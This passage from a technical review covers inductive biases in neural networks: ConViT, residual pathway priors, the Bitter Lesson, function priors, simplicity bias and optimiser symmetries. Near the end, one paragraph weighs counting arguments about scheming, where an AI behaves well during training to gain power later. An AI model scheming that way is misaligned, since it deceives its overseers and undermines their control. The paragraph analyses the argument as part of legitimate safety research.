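- With one weight, it must satisfy $0.1\,w = 1$, so $w = 10$. On the test example it predicts 13 and is off by 12.
- With three weights, infinitely many settings fit. The one with the smallest sum of squares is $w = (0.1, 1.2, 0.9)/2.26$. It predicts 0.92 and is off by only 0.08.

With one weight, only one value fits the example exactly, so all the noise in that feature goes into the weight. Extra weights allow more than one perfect fit, and the preference for small weights spreads the prediction over several features, whose noise partly cancels. Without that preference, the third model could have ended up with $w = (10, 0, 0)$ and been just as wrong as the second. The numbers are hand-picked, but the mechanism is general for models of this kind.

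Wilson describes the same process in networks using *effective dimensionality*, which counts the directions in weight space that the data pin down:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha}.$$

Each $\lambda_i$ measures how sharply the loss curves in one direction, and $\alpha$ sets the scale for what counts as sharp. If three directions have curvatures of 100, 100 and 0.01 and $\alpha = 1$, then $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about 2, although there are three weights. When ResNet-18s of different widths were trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, effective dimensionality rose with width until the networks could fit the training data. Beyond that width, effective dimensionality and test error both fell.

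Wilson concludes that larger networks often have a stronger bias towards simple functions, and cites evidence that they compress to smaller files after training. Why this happens is still an open question. One suggestion is that flat solutions take up a larger share of weight space as networks grow. Support for this comes from experiments that sample random networks until one fits the data. But the tendency has limits. When trained on 1.3 million images, a vision transformer with 307 million weights did worse than one with 86 million.

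*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) attributes the second descent in test error to well-chosen inductive biases. It also cites later work that found error curves with arbitrarily many peaks, the number depending on how the data and the learner's biases interact.

### Attention that starts as convolution

If soft biases do most of the work, an engineer could try to get the early advantage of convolution without its limit. D'Ascoli and colleagues' ConViT does this by starting the attention layers of a vision transformer as convolutions and letting training change them:

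1. Each attention head has a preferred offset $\Delta$, such as one patch up and one to the left. Nine heads cover a 3 × 3 window.
2. A patch at offset $\delta$ from the current one gets the score $-\alpha \lVert \delta - \Delta \rVert^2$, which is highest at the preferred offset. With $\alpha = 5$, a patch right next to that place gets $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, of its weight, so the head reads almost only one position.
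3. Each head multiplies what it reads by its own matrix, and the layer adds up the results. This is a convolution over patches.
4. A learned gate $g$ between 0 and 1 mixes this pattern with ordinary attention: $A = (1-g)\,A_{\text{content}} + g\,A_{\text{position}}$. It starts at about 0.73.

The gate mixes the two patterns after the softmax because the position scores are large at the start. If they were added to the content scores inside the softmax, the content would have little effect.

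D'Ascoli and colleagues trained ConViT and DeiT on fractions of ImageNet:

| Share of ImageNet | DeiT | ConViT |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.8% | 47.8% |
| 30% | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| 100% | 79.9% | 81.4% |

ConViT's lead over DeiT shrinks as data increase, but DeiT never overtakes it, as one would hope from a soft bias. ConViT had more weights in this comparison (27 million against 22 million), but it also won when both models had 48 million.

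Most of the improvement comes from giving attention direct access to relative positions, not from the convolutional start. In that larger pair, with a tenth of the data, DeiT scored 47.8% and ConViT 59.7%. A ConViT with the usual random start scored 56.9%, which is about three quarters of the gain. The convolutional start matters more if the attention weights in these layers cannot change. With all the data, a network with attention frozen in its convolutional form reached 78.6%, almost the same as DeiT's 79.1%, while one frozen in a random form reached 73.7%.

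During training, the gates in layers 6 to 10 fell to almost zero, so these layers stopped using position. Some heads in the first five layers still used it. DeiT, which did not start out local, became more local in the first few epochs, and attention in its upper layers later spread out again. Both networks moved towards local attention in early layers and global attention in late ones.

A later design, *IBiT* (Giri, 2025), multiplies attention by learned masks that start out local. Giri reports 74.2% accuracy on ImageNet, against 73.1% for ConViT and 72.2% for DeiT, all with 6 million weights. Much of this gain may come from dropping CutMix, an augmentation that pastes parts of images together. With CutMix, the masks gave 72.2%, compared with 71.5% for Giri's own run of DeiT. According to *Making Transformers Logical* (2026), Zheng and colleagues get a convolutional start by choosing the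 initial query and key weights, without changing the architecture. This improved results on small and medium datasets and stayed competitive on large ones, though training may not preserve the structure.

*Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) separates the effect of model size from that of the amount of data. Its spatial bias brought only marginal gains when larger models were pre-trained on all of ImageNet, but it helped substantially in fine-tuning on limited data, even in models with hundreds of millions of weights. A large model evidently still benefits from a bias if its data are scarce.

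### Residual pathway priors

Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, give a recipe that works for any hard constraint on a linear layer. They replace the weight matrix with a sum $W = A + B$, where $A$ obeys the constraint and $B$ is free, and add a penalty to the loss:

$$\frac{\lVert A \rVert^2}{2\sigma_a^2} + \frac{\lVert B \rVert^2}{2\sigma_b^2}.$$

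When $\sigma_a$ is large, the penalty on the constrained part $A$ is close to zero. Suppose a convolution would force two weights to be equal. If both should be 3, $A$ supplies them and $B$ stays at zero. If they should be 3 and 1, the penalty is smallest when $A$ supplies 2 and 2 and $B$ adds 1 and −1, which gives a penalty of about $(1^2 + 1^2)/2\sigma_b^2$. Almost all of the penalty therefore comes from departures from the constraint, and training will favor a departure if it reduces the rest of the loss by more than it adds to the penalty.

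On CIFAR-10, a fully connected network had an error of 37.6%, a convolutional one 12.0% and the soft version 12.6%. On four tasks with tabular data arranged as images, the soft version performed close to the better of the other two or between them, though the results varied a lot from run to run. Finzi and colleagues also varied how closely a symmetry held, for instance by adding wind to a simulated double pendulum. The soft version roughly matched the equivariant network when the symmetry was exact and the unconstrained network when the symmetry did not hold, and it beat both when the symmetry was approximate.

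The results on simulated robots were more mixed. For predictions of movement 100 steps ahead, the soft bias reduced the relative error from 3.9 to 2.75 for a swimming robot but raised it from 16.0 to 20.0 for a four-legged one.

These experiments are the best support for Wilson's view that hard constraints are unnecessary. Wilson adds that trained vision transformers can be more shift-equivariant than convolutional networks, which lose some equivariance when they shrink the image between layers. But hard constraints have two advantages that test-set accuracy does not measure.

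A hard bias can need far fewer weights than a soft one. The convolutional layer in the earlier count has 432 weights, while its soft version has 50,332,080 because it contains the whole fully connected layer. A hard bias can also be more reliable outside the training data. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares a network with built-in rotational symmetry to an unconstrained one. With augmentation, the unconstrained network performed as well on the task but never became exactly equivariant. When the training data covered only some rotations, increasing the scale did not close the gap in either performance or equivariance.

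### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computation are the most effective in the long run, "and by a large margin". In chess, Go and speech recognition, building in human knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and methods based on search and learning did better. Sutton therefore recommends building in only methods for discovering structure, and leaving out knowledge about things such as space, objects and symmetries.

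The essay treats some architectural assumptions more favourably than others. It praises modern vision networks for using "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", which are assumptions about space and symmetry. The lesson is therefore clearer as a warning against building in detailed knowledge by hand than as a rule about layers.

The lesson's record as a prediction about layers is mixed. The vision transformer and AlphaFold 3 support it. So does the fully connected network on CIFAR-10, except that it depends on data augmentation, which is also human knowledge. Smith and colleagues say that their result reinforces the lesson, because data and compute mattered more than the choice between two sensible architectures. But their result contradicts the claim that the benefit of built-in knowledge levels off, at least for convolution on photographs at the scales they tried.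 The force-field experiments contradict that claim more directly, because equivariant models improved more with scale.

Sutton's argument also depends on computation getting cheaper, but many fields lack data more than computation. Faster chips do not provide data on more patients with a rare disease, and demonstrating a task to a robot takes about as long as it did in 2019. In these fields, a bias that reduces the number of examples needed remains useful until someone finds a substitute for the missing data. Pre-training is a partial substitute, but in Shao and colleagues' experiments, the architecture still made a 33.5-point difference after pre-training.

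For most real problems, nobody can yet calculate in advance how strong a bias should be. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) notes that matching an architecture to a dataset still relies largely on trial and error, and that principled methods exist only in limited settings such as Boolean functions. In practice, engineers train several candidate architectures and compare them on held-out data. They have to repeat the comparison when the dataset grows, because the ranking may change.

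## Which functions a network favours before it is trained

When a network's weights are set at random, before training, it computes some functions far more often than others. In most designs in common use, the frequent functions are simple. The architecture therefore has a soft bias separate from any preference that gradient descent adds. In small experiments, random networks that happen to fit the training data can generalise well, but researchers disagree about how broadly this holds, especially for wide networks.

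### From weights to functions

Take a single unit that reads two bits and outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$, and 0 otherwise. If each of its three weights can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. They divide among the 16 possible functions like this:

| Function | Number of settings |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 4 |
| Eleven others, such as "both bits are 1" | 1 each |
| Three others, such as "exactly one bit is 1" | 0 |

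The counts are uneven because many settings are redundant. With $b = -1$, eight of the nine choices of $w_1$ and $w_2$ never bring the sum above zero, so they all give the same function.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call the rule that assigns a function $f_\theta$ to each setting $\theta$ of the weights the *parameter-function map*. The *function prior* is the probability that randomly drawn weights give a particular function:

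$$P(f) = \Pr_{\theta}\,[\,f_\theta = f\,].$$

For the single unit with all settings equally likely, "always 0" has a prior of 12/27, or 44%.

The prior matters when several functions fit the data. Suppose the training examples show the output 0 for 00, 01 and 10. Two of the unit's functions fit, "always 0" and "both bits are 1", and they disagree about 11. A learner that gives equal weight to every fitting function has no basis for choosing between them, as in Mitchell's argument. A learner that draws random weights until they fit the examples will end at "always 0" 12 times out of 13, which is correct only if the target function also outputs 0 for 11.

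### Random networks on seven bits

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated the prior of a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one binary output. Its units use the *ReLU* function, $\max(0, z)$. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, and the network can represent almost all of them. If all these functions were equally likely, ten billion random draws would almost certainly all give different functions.

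Some functions came up repeatedly. The $r$th most common function had a probability close to $1/(r \ln 2^{128})$, a pattern known as Zipf's law, which gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%. If the law holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. This range is an extrapolation, because even ten billion draws sample only the most common functions.

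To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote out each function's 128 outputs as a string and used a standard compression method, Lempel-Ziv, to see how short a description it allowed. They compared the results with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $K(f)$ is the estimated description length, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on the function. With $a = 1$, every extra bit of description halves the maximum probability. The reasoning is that anyone who knows the map can give common functions short code names, as Morse code does with common letters. A function with probability $p$ needs a code of only about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. If the map itself is simple to describe, a common function must therefore have a short description.

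The bound prevents complex functions from being common, but it doesn't guarantee that simple functions are common, since a map that gave every function the same tiny probability would also satisfy it. The evidence that networks are biased therefore comes from the sampling, where all the high-probability functions had low complexity. Other measures of complexity, such as the length of the shortest logical expression for the function, gave similar results. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found the same correlation in a four-layer convolutional network with random weights when they looked at how it labelled 1,000 images from CIFAR-10.

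After training, the seven-bit network generalised well on simple targets and badly on complex ones. We would expect this if the prior were responsible, but simple targets might be easier for other reasons. A stronger test would be to change the prior and check whether generalisation also changes. This is hard with ReLU networks, because their prior hardly depends on how the initial weights are drawn.

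Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, replaced ReLU with *tanh*, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. In a ten-layer tanh network, larger initial weights weaken the preference for simple functions. The researchers trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set. The researchers compared networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation $\sigma_w$ of 1, networks with a $\sigma_w$ of 8, and an unbiased learner that picked uniformly among all the fitting functions.

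The unbiased learner did no better than chance. On simple targets, the network with $\sigma_w = 8$ made significantly more errors than the one with $\sigma_w = 1$ and usually learned a function more complex than the target. On very complex targets, both networks did badly.

It is surprising that the second network did so much worse, because its prior still favours simplicity enormously. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. But complex functions are also far more numerous. The number of functions with description length $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so if each of them has a probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, their combined probability is proportional to

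$$2^K \cdot 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. With $\alpha = 0.8$, functions of length 100 are together $2^{16}$, or about 65,000, times as likely as functions of length 20. The network with $\sigma_w = 1$ was close to $\alpha = 1$, and the one with $\sigma_w = 8$ was below it.

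Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, proves that efficient learning requires a prior that follows Zipf's law. A flatter prior guarantees some error on new inputs, while a steeper one underfits many targets.

A strong soft bias can also make a hard limit unnecessary. In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity. As they raised this limit beyond the complexity of the target, the unbiased learner's error grew steadily. The error of the network with $\sigma_w = 1$ barely changed, because it rarely learned the more complex functions even when the limit allowed them.

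Larger initial weights might harm training in some way unrelated to the prior. To check, Mingard and colleagues predicted the outcome of training without simulating it. A function that is wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of inputs fits $m$ random examples with probability $(1-\epsilon)^m$. For 10% errors and 64 examples, this is 0.12%. Multiplying the prior by this probability predicted well how complex the trained networks' functions would be, for both values of $\sigma_w$. The prediction is coarse because it groups functions by complexity, but its success makes it much more likely that the prior caused the difference.

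Fully connected tanh networks also generalised worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when their initial weights were larger or they had more layers. The researchers couldn't repeat the whole calculation on these datasets because the problems are too big. They claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all, not why one good network does better than another, which is usually what an engineer wants to know.

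### The components behind simplicity bias

The contrast between ReLU and tanh suggests that simplicity bias depends on design choices. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) tested many such choices on untrained networks. They gave each network random weights and computed its output over a grid of inputs. With two inputs, the result is a greyscale image. They then measured the output's complexity in three ways: how high its frequencies are, what order of polynomial is needed to describe it, and how well it compresses. The three measures mostly agreed.

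| Lowers complexity | Little or no effect | Raises complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar functions | Width | Tanh, sine and Gaussian functions |
| Small weights | Size of the bias terms | Large weights |
| Layer normalisation | | Depth |
| Residual connections | | Multiplying internal signals together |

ReLU networks were an exception to two of these entries, because they stayed simple at any depth and weight size. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number $c$ only multiplies its output by the same number, since $\max(0, cz) = c\max(0, z)$. Larger weights therefore stretch the function vertically without adding more ups and downs. With tanh, larger weights turn a gentle slope into nearly a step, and further layers combine these steps into rapidly changing patterns. Layer normalisation cancels the effect of weight size by rescaling each layer's signals, and residual connections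 let signals bypass the nonlinear functions.

The bias can also disappear. Teney and colleagues built a network that adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies, with random strengths that do not favour low frequencies over high ones. The resulting functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but the researchers call it "practically useless" because it is not biased towards any level of complexity.

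A preference for simplicity is a disadvantage for some targets. In one task, the input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the label alternate faster. A ReLU network could fit the training data in all three versions but generalised only in the easiest. Some networks with other nonlinear functions learned every version once the researchers multiplied the input to those functions by a suitable constant. The best constant was larger for faster-changing targets, as expected if increasing it brings the network's preferred complexity closer to the target's. Other networks failed at every setting of the constant, so matching the target's overall complexity isn't sufficient.

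The same adjustment affected which of two clues a network used. Teney and colleagues placed a coloured band beside images of handwritten digits, so that both the colour and the digit predicted the label. Networks with a strong bias towards simplicity relied on the colour. Networks made the most use of the digit at an intermediate setting, and became worse at using it as the bias weakened further.

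The complexity of the function a network computes before training seems to reflect the architecture's bias rather than cause what the network learns. To test whether the starting point itself influences the result, Teney and colleagues took a network with a simplicity bias and started it from weights that gave a complex function. Training did not lead to a complex solution.

Untrained transformers show similar patterns. The study tested GPT-2, an early language model, with random weights. Given a single random token, the model generated 100 more. On average over 1,000 sequences, the output was relatively compressible. Replacing the model's usual nonlinear function with ReLU made the sequences simpler still, while tanh or sine made them more complex. However, most of the study used small networks, and an untrained transformer's repetitive output is only indirect evidence about what a trained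 one will learn.

### Tuning a transformer to one task

If nonlinear functions have so much influence, the standard ones may not be the best choice for every task. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, replaced a transformer's GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and its softmax with adjustable curves made of straight segments. They then worked in two stages:

1. They trained the weights on one part of a dataset and adjusted the curves on another. Several networks with different random weights shared the same curves, so that the curves could not adapt to one particular network.
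2. They froze the curves, discarded the weights and trained a new network from scratch, either on the same task or on a different one.

In the second stage, the curves are a fixed part of the architecture, so any improvement over an ordinary transformer comes from a better inductive bias, not from extra trainable weights.

The new networks learned four-digit addition and a nested arithmetic task two to three times as fast. Results also varied less between training runs, and accuracy on new examples improved on some tasks. For copying, the researchers started from ALiBi, the position encoding that penalises distance. They adjusted the weights on strings of up to 10 symbols and the curves on strings of up to 15. Accuracy improved on strings of 16 to 20 symbols, but the networks still did not copy reliably at every length.

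These gains seldom carried over to other algorithmic tasks. Curves tuned for addition helped with adding reversed numbers, but many other combinations of curve and task did worse than a standard transformer. Teney and colleagues think this explains why so many proposed improvements to transformers succeed on toy problems but are not widely used.

The pattern was the opposite on language. For simple children's stories, tuned curves improved the accuracy of next-token prediction in 11 of 12 model sizes, usually by less than one percentage point and by 2.4 points at most. The gains were somewhat larger for computer code. The tuned curves worked about equally well across datasets, including English and code. Nearly all the benefit came from replacing GELU. Softmax hardly changed when training started from it and could adjust it, which suggests that it is already close to a local optimum.

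Standard transformers thus seem to have a bias that generally suits text but suits exact procedures poorly. The experiments were tiny by the standards of commercial language models, and the differences may vanish with more data. The search also covered only new nonlinear functions, so an architecture that suits both kinds of task may still exist.

### Why a random fit can generalise

One way to test the function prior's effect is to draw random weights, without gradient descent, until a network fits every training example. This method, called *guess and check*, accepts any network that fits, so if the resulting networks generalise, that is due to the architecture and the distribution of the random weights.

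Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove that a large network with randomly drawn weights that fit the training data typically generalises if some small network computes the target exactly.

The first part shows how many examples are enough for a given $\tilde p$. After about $1/\tilde p$ guesses, the learner will probably have drawn the target itself, so it usually stops by then. It is in effect choosing from a list of about $1/\tilde p$ random functions. A function with an error of at least $\epsilon$ fits $n$ examples with a probability of at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$, or roughly $e^{-\epsilon n}$. To make it unlikely that any bad function on the list gets through, the learner needs about

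$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\tilde p)}{\epsilon}$$

examples, plus a small term that depends on the desired confidence.

The second part shows that $\tilde p$ is larger than one might expect. Suppose a network has 10 inputs, 1,000 hidden units, one output and no bias terms, and each of its 11,000 weights takes one of 16 values, including zero. Suppose a network with only three hidden units can compute the target. The large network computes the same function if three of its hidden units copy the small network and the other 997 have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes 33 weights in the copy and 997 outgoing weights, or 1,030 in total. The remaining 9,970 weights can take any value, so $\tilde p$ is at least $16^{-1030}$.

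This probability is tiny, but the formula uses only its logarithm. For an error of 10%, the formula gives about 29,000 examples. Treating every setting of the 11,000 weights as a separate function would give about 305,000. Redundancy made "always 0" common in the single unit, and it does the same here for every function that a small network can compute.

The argument extends to deeper networks and to convolutional ones, where channels take the place of units. It works best if each unit has its own scaling factor, as with batch normalisation, because setting that one factor to zero switches off the whole unit. To see what the theorem would require in practice, Buzaglo and colleagues considered a ResNet-18 with a 30% error on ImageNet. Their bound would account for that error if a network with an eighth as many channels, and about 241,000 weights, computed the labels, but nobody knows whether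 such a network exists.

The theorem requires the weights of deep networks to come from a finite set of values, because with continuous weights the chance of drawing an exact copy is zero. It also requires training labels without errors. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) remove both requirements for ReLU networks.

Consider a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$, and a large one of width $W$ and depth $D$, with all weights drawn uniformly between $-M$ and $M$. The small network must approximate the target closely on every possible input. Madhow and Wang first extend it to depth $D$, then "lift" it into the large network:

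- In each layer, $w$ units copy the small network. Their weights only have to be close to the originals.
- The other units get strongly negative bias terms and very small weights from the copying units, so that their outputs are always zero.
- The weights that carry those zeros onwards can take any value, because they have no effect.

With $w = 10$ and $W = 1{,}000$, 99% of the weights between two hidden layers are completely free. The large networks that nearly reproduce the small one therefore fill a substantial volume of weight space, whatever the number of training examples. The volume of networks that fit the examples but generalise badly shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. With enough data, a random fit will almost certainly belong to the good group. Its error, defined as the probability that its output misses the target by more than a set tolerance, is at most on the order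 of

$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

leaving out logarithms and the numbers of inputs and outputs. There are roughly $wWD$ weights that cannot vary freely, which explains most of the formula. The factor $d$ appears because small deviations in the weights can grow from layer to layer, so a deeper network has to be copied more precisely.

If $m$ training labels are wrong, the bound becomes $W(wD+m)d/n$. Madhow and Wang prove this by adding a component to the small network that fits each wrong label with a narrow spike and leaves the function almost unchanged elsewhere. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound is at best about $W$ times that share, so for a network 1,000 units wide it is uninformative unless fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong.

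Even with perfect labels, these guarantees need a lot of data. For $w = 10$, $d = 3$, $W = 1{,}000$ and $D = 10$, the bound becomes useful only well above $wdWD = 300{,}000$ examples. This is still much better than a bound based on the network's roughly ten million weights. But both theorems give weaker guarantees as the large network gets wider, so they show that excess width may do little harm but can't explain why wider networks often generalise better.

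### Guessing compared with gradient descent

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested guess and check and other gradient-free methods. They concluded that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser. According to Buzaglo and colleagues, guess-and-check experiments are impossible with more than a few dozen training examples. If each new example halved the share of random networks that fit, 40 examples would take about a trillion guesses.

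*Neural Redshift* attributes this result more specifically to how the architecture maps weights to functions, because Teney and colleagues could reproduce it with a different loss function but not with their unbiased sine network. They consider "loss landscapes" a slightly misleading name for the cause.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, reached a different conclusion about width. They also used few training examples and compared trained networks with random ones that fit the data. Wider networks generalised better only if gradient descent had trained them. Greater depth made both kinds of network generalise worse, so Peleg and Hein attribute that effect to the architecture. According to Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Peleg and Hein found confounding factors in the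 earlier experiments, which had suggested that width also helps random networks that fit the data. Peleg and Hein's result on depth may have a similar problem, since it conflicts with much other evidence.

To avoid such complications, Alexander and colleagues studied a problem simple enough for proofs. The learner has to reconstruct a table of numbers from partial measurements, knowing nothing else about it. The true table has *low rank*, which in the simplest case means that every row is a multiple of the same row. For example, if three entries of a two-by-two table are

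$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & ? \end{pmatrix},$$

the missing one must be 6. The network represents the table as a product of weight matrices, $W_d \cdots W_2 W_1$, in some cases with a nonlinear function between them.

Alexander and colleagues prove that guess and check gets worse as these matrices get wider. Each entry of the product is then a sum of many random terms, and the entries behave more and more like independent random numbers, so three entries contain no information about the fourth. In the limit, a random network that fits the measurements predicts the rest of the table no better than one chosen without using them. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small initial weights does find the right table when there are two matrices and no nonlinear functions. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first proven case in which guess and check does worse than gradient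 descent.

Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, so a deep network favours tables close to rank one before it is trained. When the true table has rank one, the probability that guess and check fails shrinks at least as fast as $1/d$ as the depth $d$ grows. Experiments with five-by-five tables and 15 measurements agreed with both theorems. Gradient descent did well at every width and depth when the network was linear or used tanh, but less well with a variant of ReLU.

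The theorem on width applies to nonlinear functions that are symmetric about zero, such as tanh, but not to ReLU. The theorem on depth excludes all nonlinear functions. The problem is also unusual because each column of the table corresponds to the network's output for a separate input, and these inputs have nothing in common. Two seven-bit strings, by contrast, usually share some bits, so a random network's outputs for them remain related even when the network is very wide. This is probably why Mingard and colleagues found that a calculation for infinitely wide networks closely matched their trained ones.

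These results conflict less than they seem to. Alexander and colleagues keep the number of measurements fixed while width grows without limit, a setting where the guarantees of Buzaglo and colleagues, and of Madhow and Wang, also become useless. All of these results are compatible with much of generalisation coming from the function prior, at least in small problems with simple targets. But the best evidence on width suggests that its benefits come from gradient descent. No one can run guess and check on large networks, so it cannot settle the question for them.

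### Counting functions or counting weights

The same distinction matters in a dispute about *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses a counting argument for expecting it. Many goals would give a system reason to scheme, and far fewer would make it behave as its developers intend, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that similar reasoning would show that neural networks cannot generalise, since nearly all functions that fit the training data fail on new inputs. Mingard and colleagues' unbiased learner confirms that a uniform count of functions makes this false prediction. The objection is therefore strong against an argument that treats every possible goal as equally likely,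 but weaker against one that counts settings of the weights, because that count can correctly predict good generalisation. In the single-unit example, two functions fit the data, but the settings favoured one by 12 to 1. A count of settings might favour schemers or the opposite, depending on how much of weight space produces each kind of system, and gradient descent could change the odds again. Nobody seems to have measured those volumes, so the number of possible goals is weak evidence in either direction.

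## How architecture and optimiser together decide which solutions are reached

A wide enough fully connected network can represent any convolutional network, yet on images it needs far more examples and is usually less accurate. The better functions are in its hypothesis space, but training doesn't find them. A *reachable solution* is a function that a given architecture, initialisation and optimiser will find in practice, not just one the architecture can represent. Because reachability depends on all three, changing the starting weights or the training algorithm can change the bias of the same architecture.

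### Training that ignores the pixel grid

*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient Than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) explains the difference by a symmetry of the training algorithm. An image with $d$ pixels can be treated as a point in a space with $d$ axes, one for each pixel. Rotating all the points about the origin mixes the brightness of every pixel with that of every other, so the results look like noise rather than turned pictures. But a fully connected network trained by gradient descent learns the rotated data just as well as it learns the originals.

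A unit in the first layer sees an input $x$ only through the product $w \cdot x$ with its weights $w$. If $U$ is a rotation or reflection, then $(Uw)\cdot(Ux) = w \cdot x$, so a network with rotated first-layer weights treats rotated inputs just as the original network treats the original ones. The gradient $g$ for $w$ is a weighted sum of training inputs and therefore rotates with them. After one step, the weights in the rotated problem are

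$$Uw - \eta\, Ug = U(w - \eta g),$$

which is again the rotated version of the original weights, and the same holds after every later step. If the initial weights are Gaussian, $Uw$ is exactly as likely a starting point as $w$. Averaged over random starts, the two problems therefore have the same test error.

Other training procedures have larger or smaller symmetries:

| Training a fully connected network with | Changes to all inputs that make no difference |
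|---|---|
| Gradient descent or momentum, Gaussian initial weights | Any rotation or reflection |
| Adam or AdaGrad, independent and symmetric initial weights | Reordering the inputs or flipping their signs |
| Newton's method, all initial weights zero | Any invertible linear transformation |

A fully connected network has to be equally good at every rotated version of a task, so it needs more training examples. A convolutional network does not have this rotation symmetry, because each of its windows covers particular pixels.

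Li and colleagues illustrate this limitation with inputs of $d$ numbers that are all zero except one, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the sign of that number. Suppose $d = 100$ and there are 49 training examples. Their non-zero numbers occupy at most 49 positions, so there is at least a 51% chance that a new input $x$ has its non-zero number in one of the other positions. Reflecting that axis leaves the training set unchanged and turns $x$ into $-x$. By symmetry, the trained network is as likely to output $+1$ for $x$ as for $-x$. The correct labels are opposite, so the network is wrong half the time on such inputs, and its total error is at least 25.5%. For any $d$, training on fewer than $d/2$ examples leaves an error of at least 1/4.

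A convolutional network with a filter one number wide, followed by a sum over all positions, has a single weight to learn here. The weight only needs to be positive, so one example is enough.

The main theorem gives a larger gap. The input is now $2d$ numbers of Gaussian noise, and the label indicates whether the squares in the first half add up to more than those in the second half. A fully connected network needs on the order of $d^2$ examples to get below a certain fixed error, while a two-layer convolutional network needs a number that doesn't depend on $d$. Gaussian noise has the same distribution after any rotation, so the learner can only find out from the labels which rotated version of the task it is facing. A rotation in $d$ dimensions has $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters, and each label supplies at most one bit. The bound applies to every algorithm with the rotation symmetry, so tuning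 the learning rate, the momentum or a penalty on squared weights can't avoid it.

A regression version of the theorem has explicit constants and takes as its target a weighted sum of the squared inputs, with unknown weights. For $d = 100$, a fully connected network needs at least 4,634 examples to guarantee a squared error below 10% of the labels' mean square, while a convolutional network needs at most 100.

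These tasks favour convolution. In the main theorem, for instance, the convolutional network can pool over blocks that coincide with the two halves of the input. But Li and colleagues also ran a less tailored experiment, in which the label indicated whether the first colour channel of an image had a larger sum of squares than the second. Convolutional networks consistently outperformed fully connected ones, both on noise and on CIFAR-10 images. The CIFAR-10 result matters more, since photographs have structure that a fully connected network could in principle exploit.

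The $d^2$ bound does not apply to Adam, which divides the step for each weight by a running measure of that weight's own gradients and so depends on the choice of axes. Adam still treats all pixels alike, and for algorithms with this weaker symmetry Li and colleagues prove a smaller gap, in which a fully connected network needs on the order of $d$ examples and a convolutional network needs a constant number. The task is to tell whether the two bright pixels in a row of $d$ are adjacent or have one pixel between them. Suppose a new image has pixels 5 and 6 lit, and no training image lights pixel 6 or 7. Swapping pixels 6 and 7 leaves the training set unchanged but turns the new image into one with pixels 5 and 7 lit, which has the opposite label. A fully connected network trained with Adam needs at least $d/10$ examples to reach 25% error. For 1,000 pixels that is 100 examples, whereas a convolutional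 network has a 99% chance of learning the task perfectly from nine.

### Two linear networks with different preferences

The rotation argument shows that gradient descent on a fully connected network fails to find certain solutions, but not which ones it reaches instead. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) works this out exactly for networks without nonlinear functions.

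A linear network outputs $\beta \cdot x$, where $\beta$ is a list of numbers computed by combining the weights of all the layers. A fully connected linear network can produce any $\beta$, and so can a convolutional one whose filters are as wide as the input and whose last layer is fully connected, so their hypothesis spaces are identical. If a linear function can separate two classes of training examples, there are usually infinitely many that do, and the loss alone doesn't determine which one training reaches.

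The loss in the analysis is $e^{-y\,\beta\cdot x}$ for an example with label $y = \pm 1$. It keeps falling as $\beta$ gets longer, so training never settles on a length, but the direction of $\beta$ converges. In a fully connected network of any depth, it converges to the direction that solves

$$\min_\beta \lVert \beta \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_n\, \beta \cdot x_n \ge 1 \ \text{ for every example } n.$$

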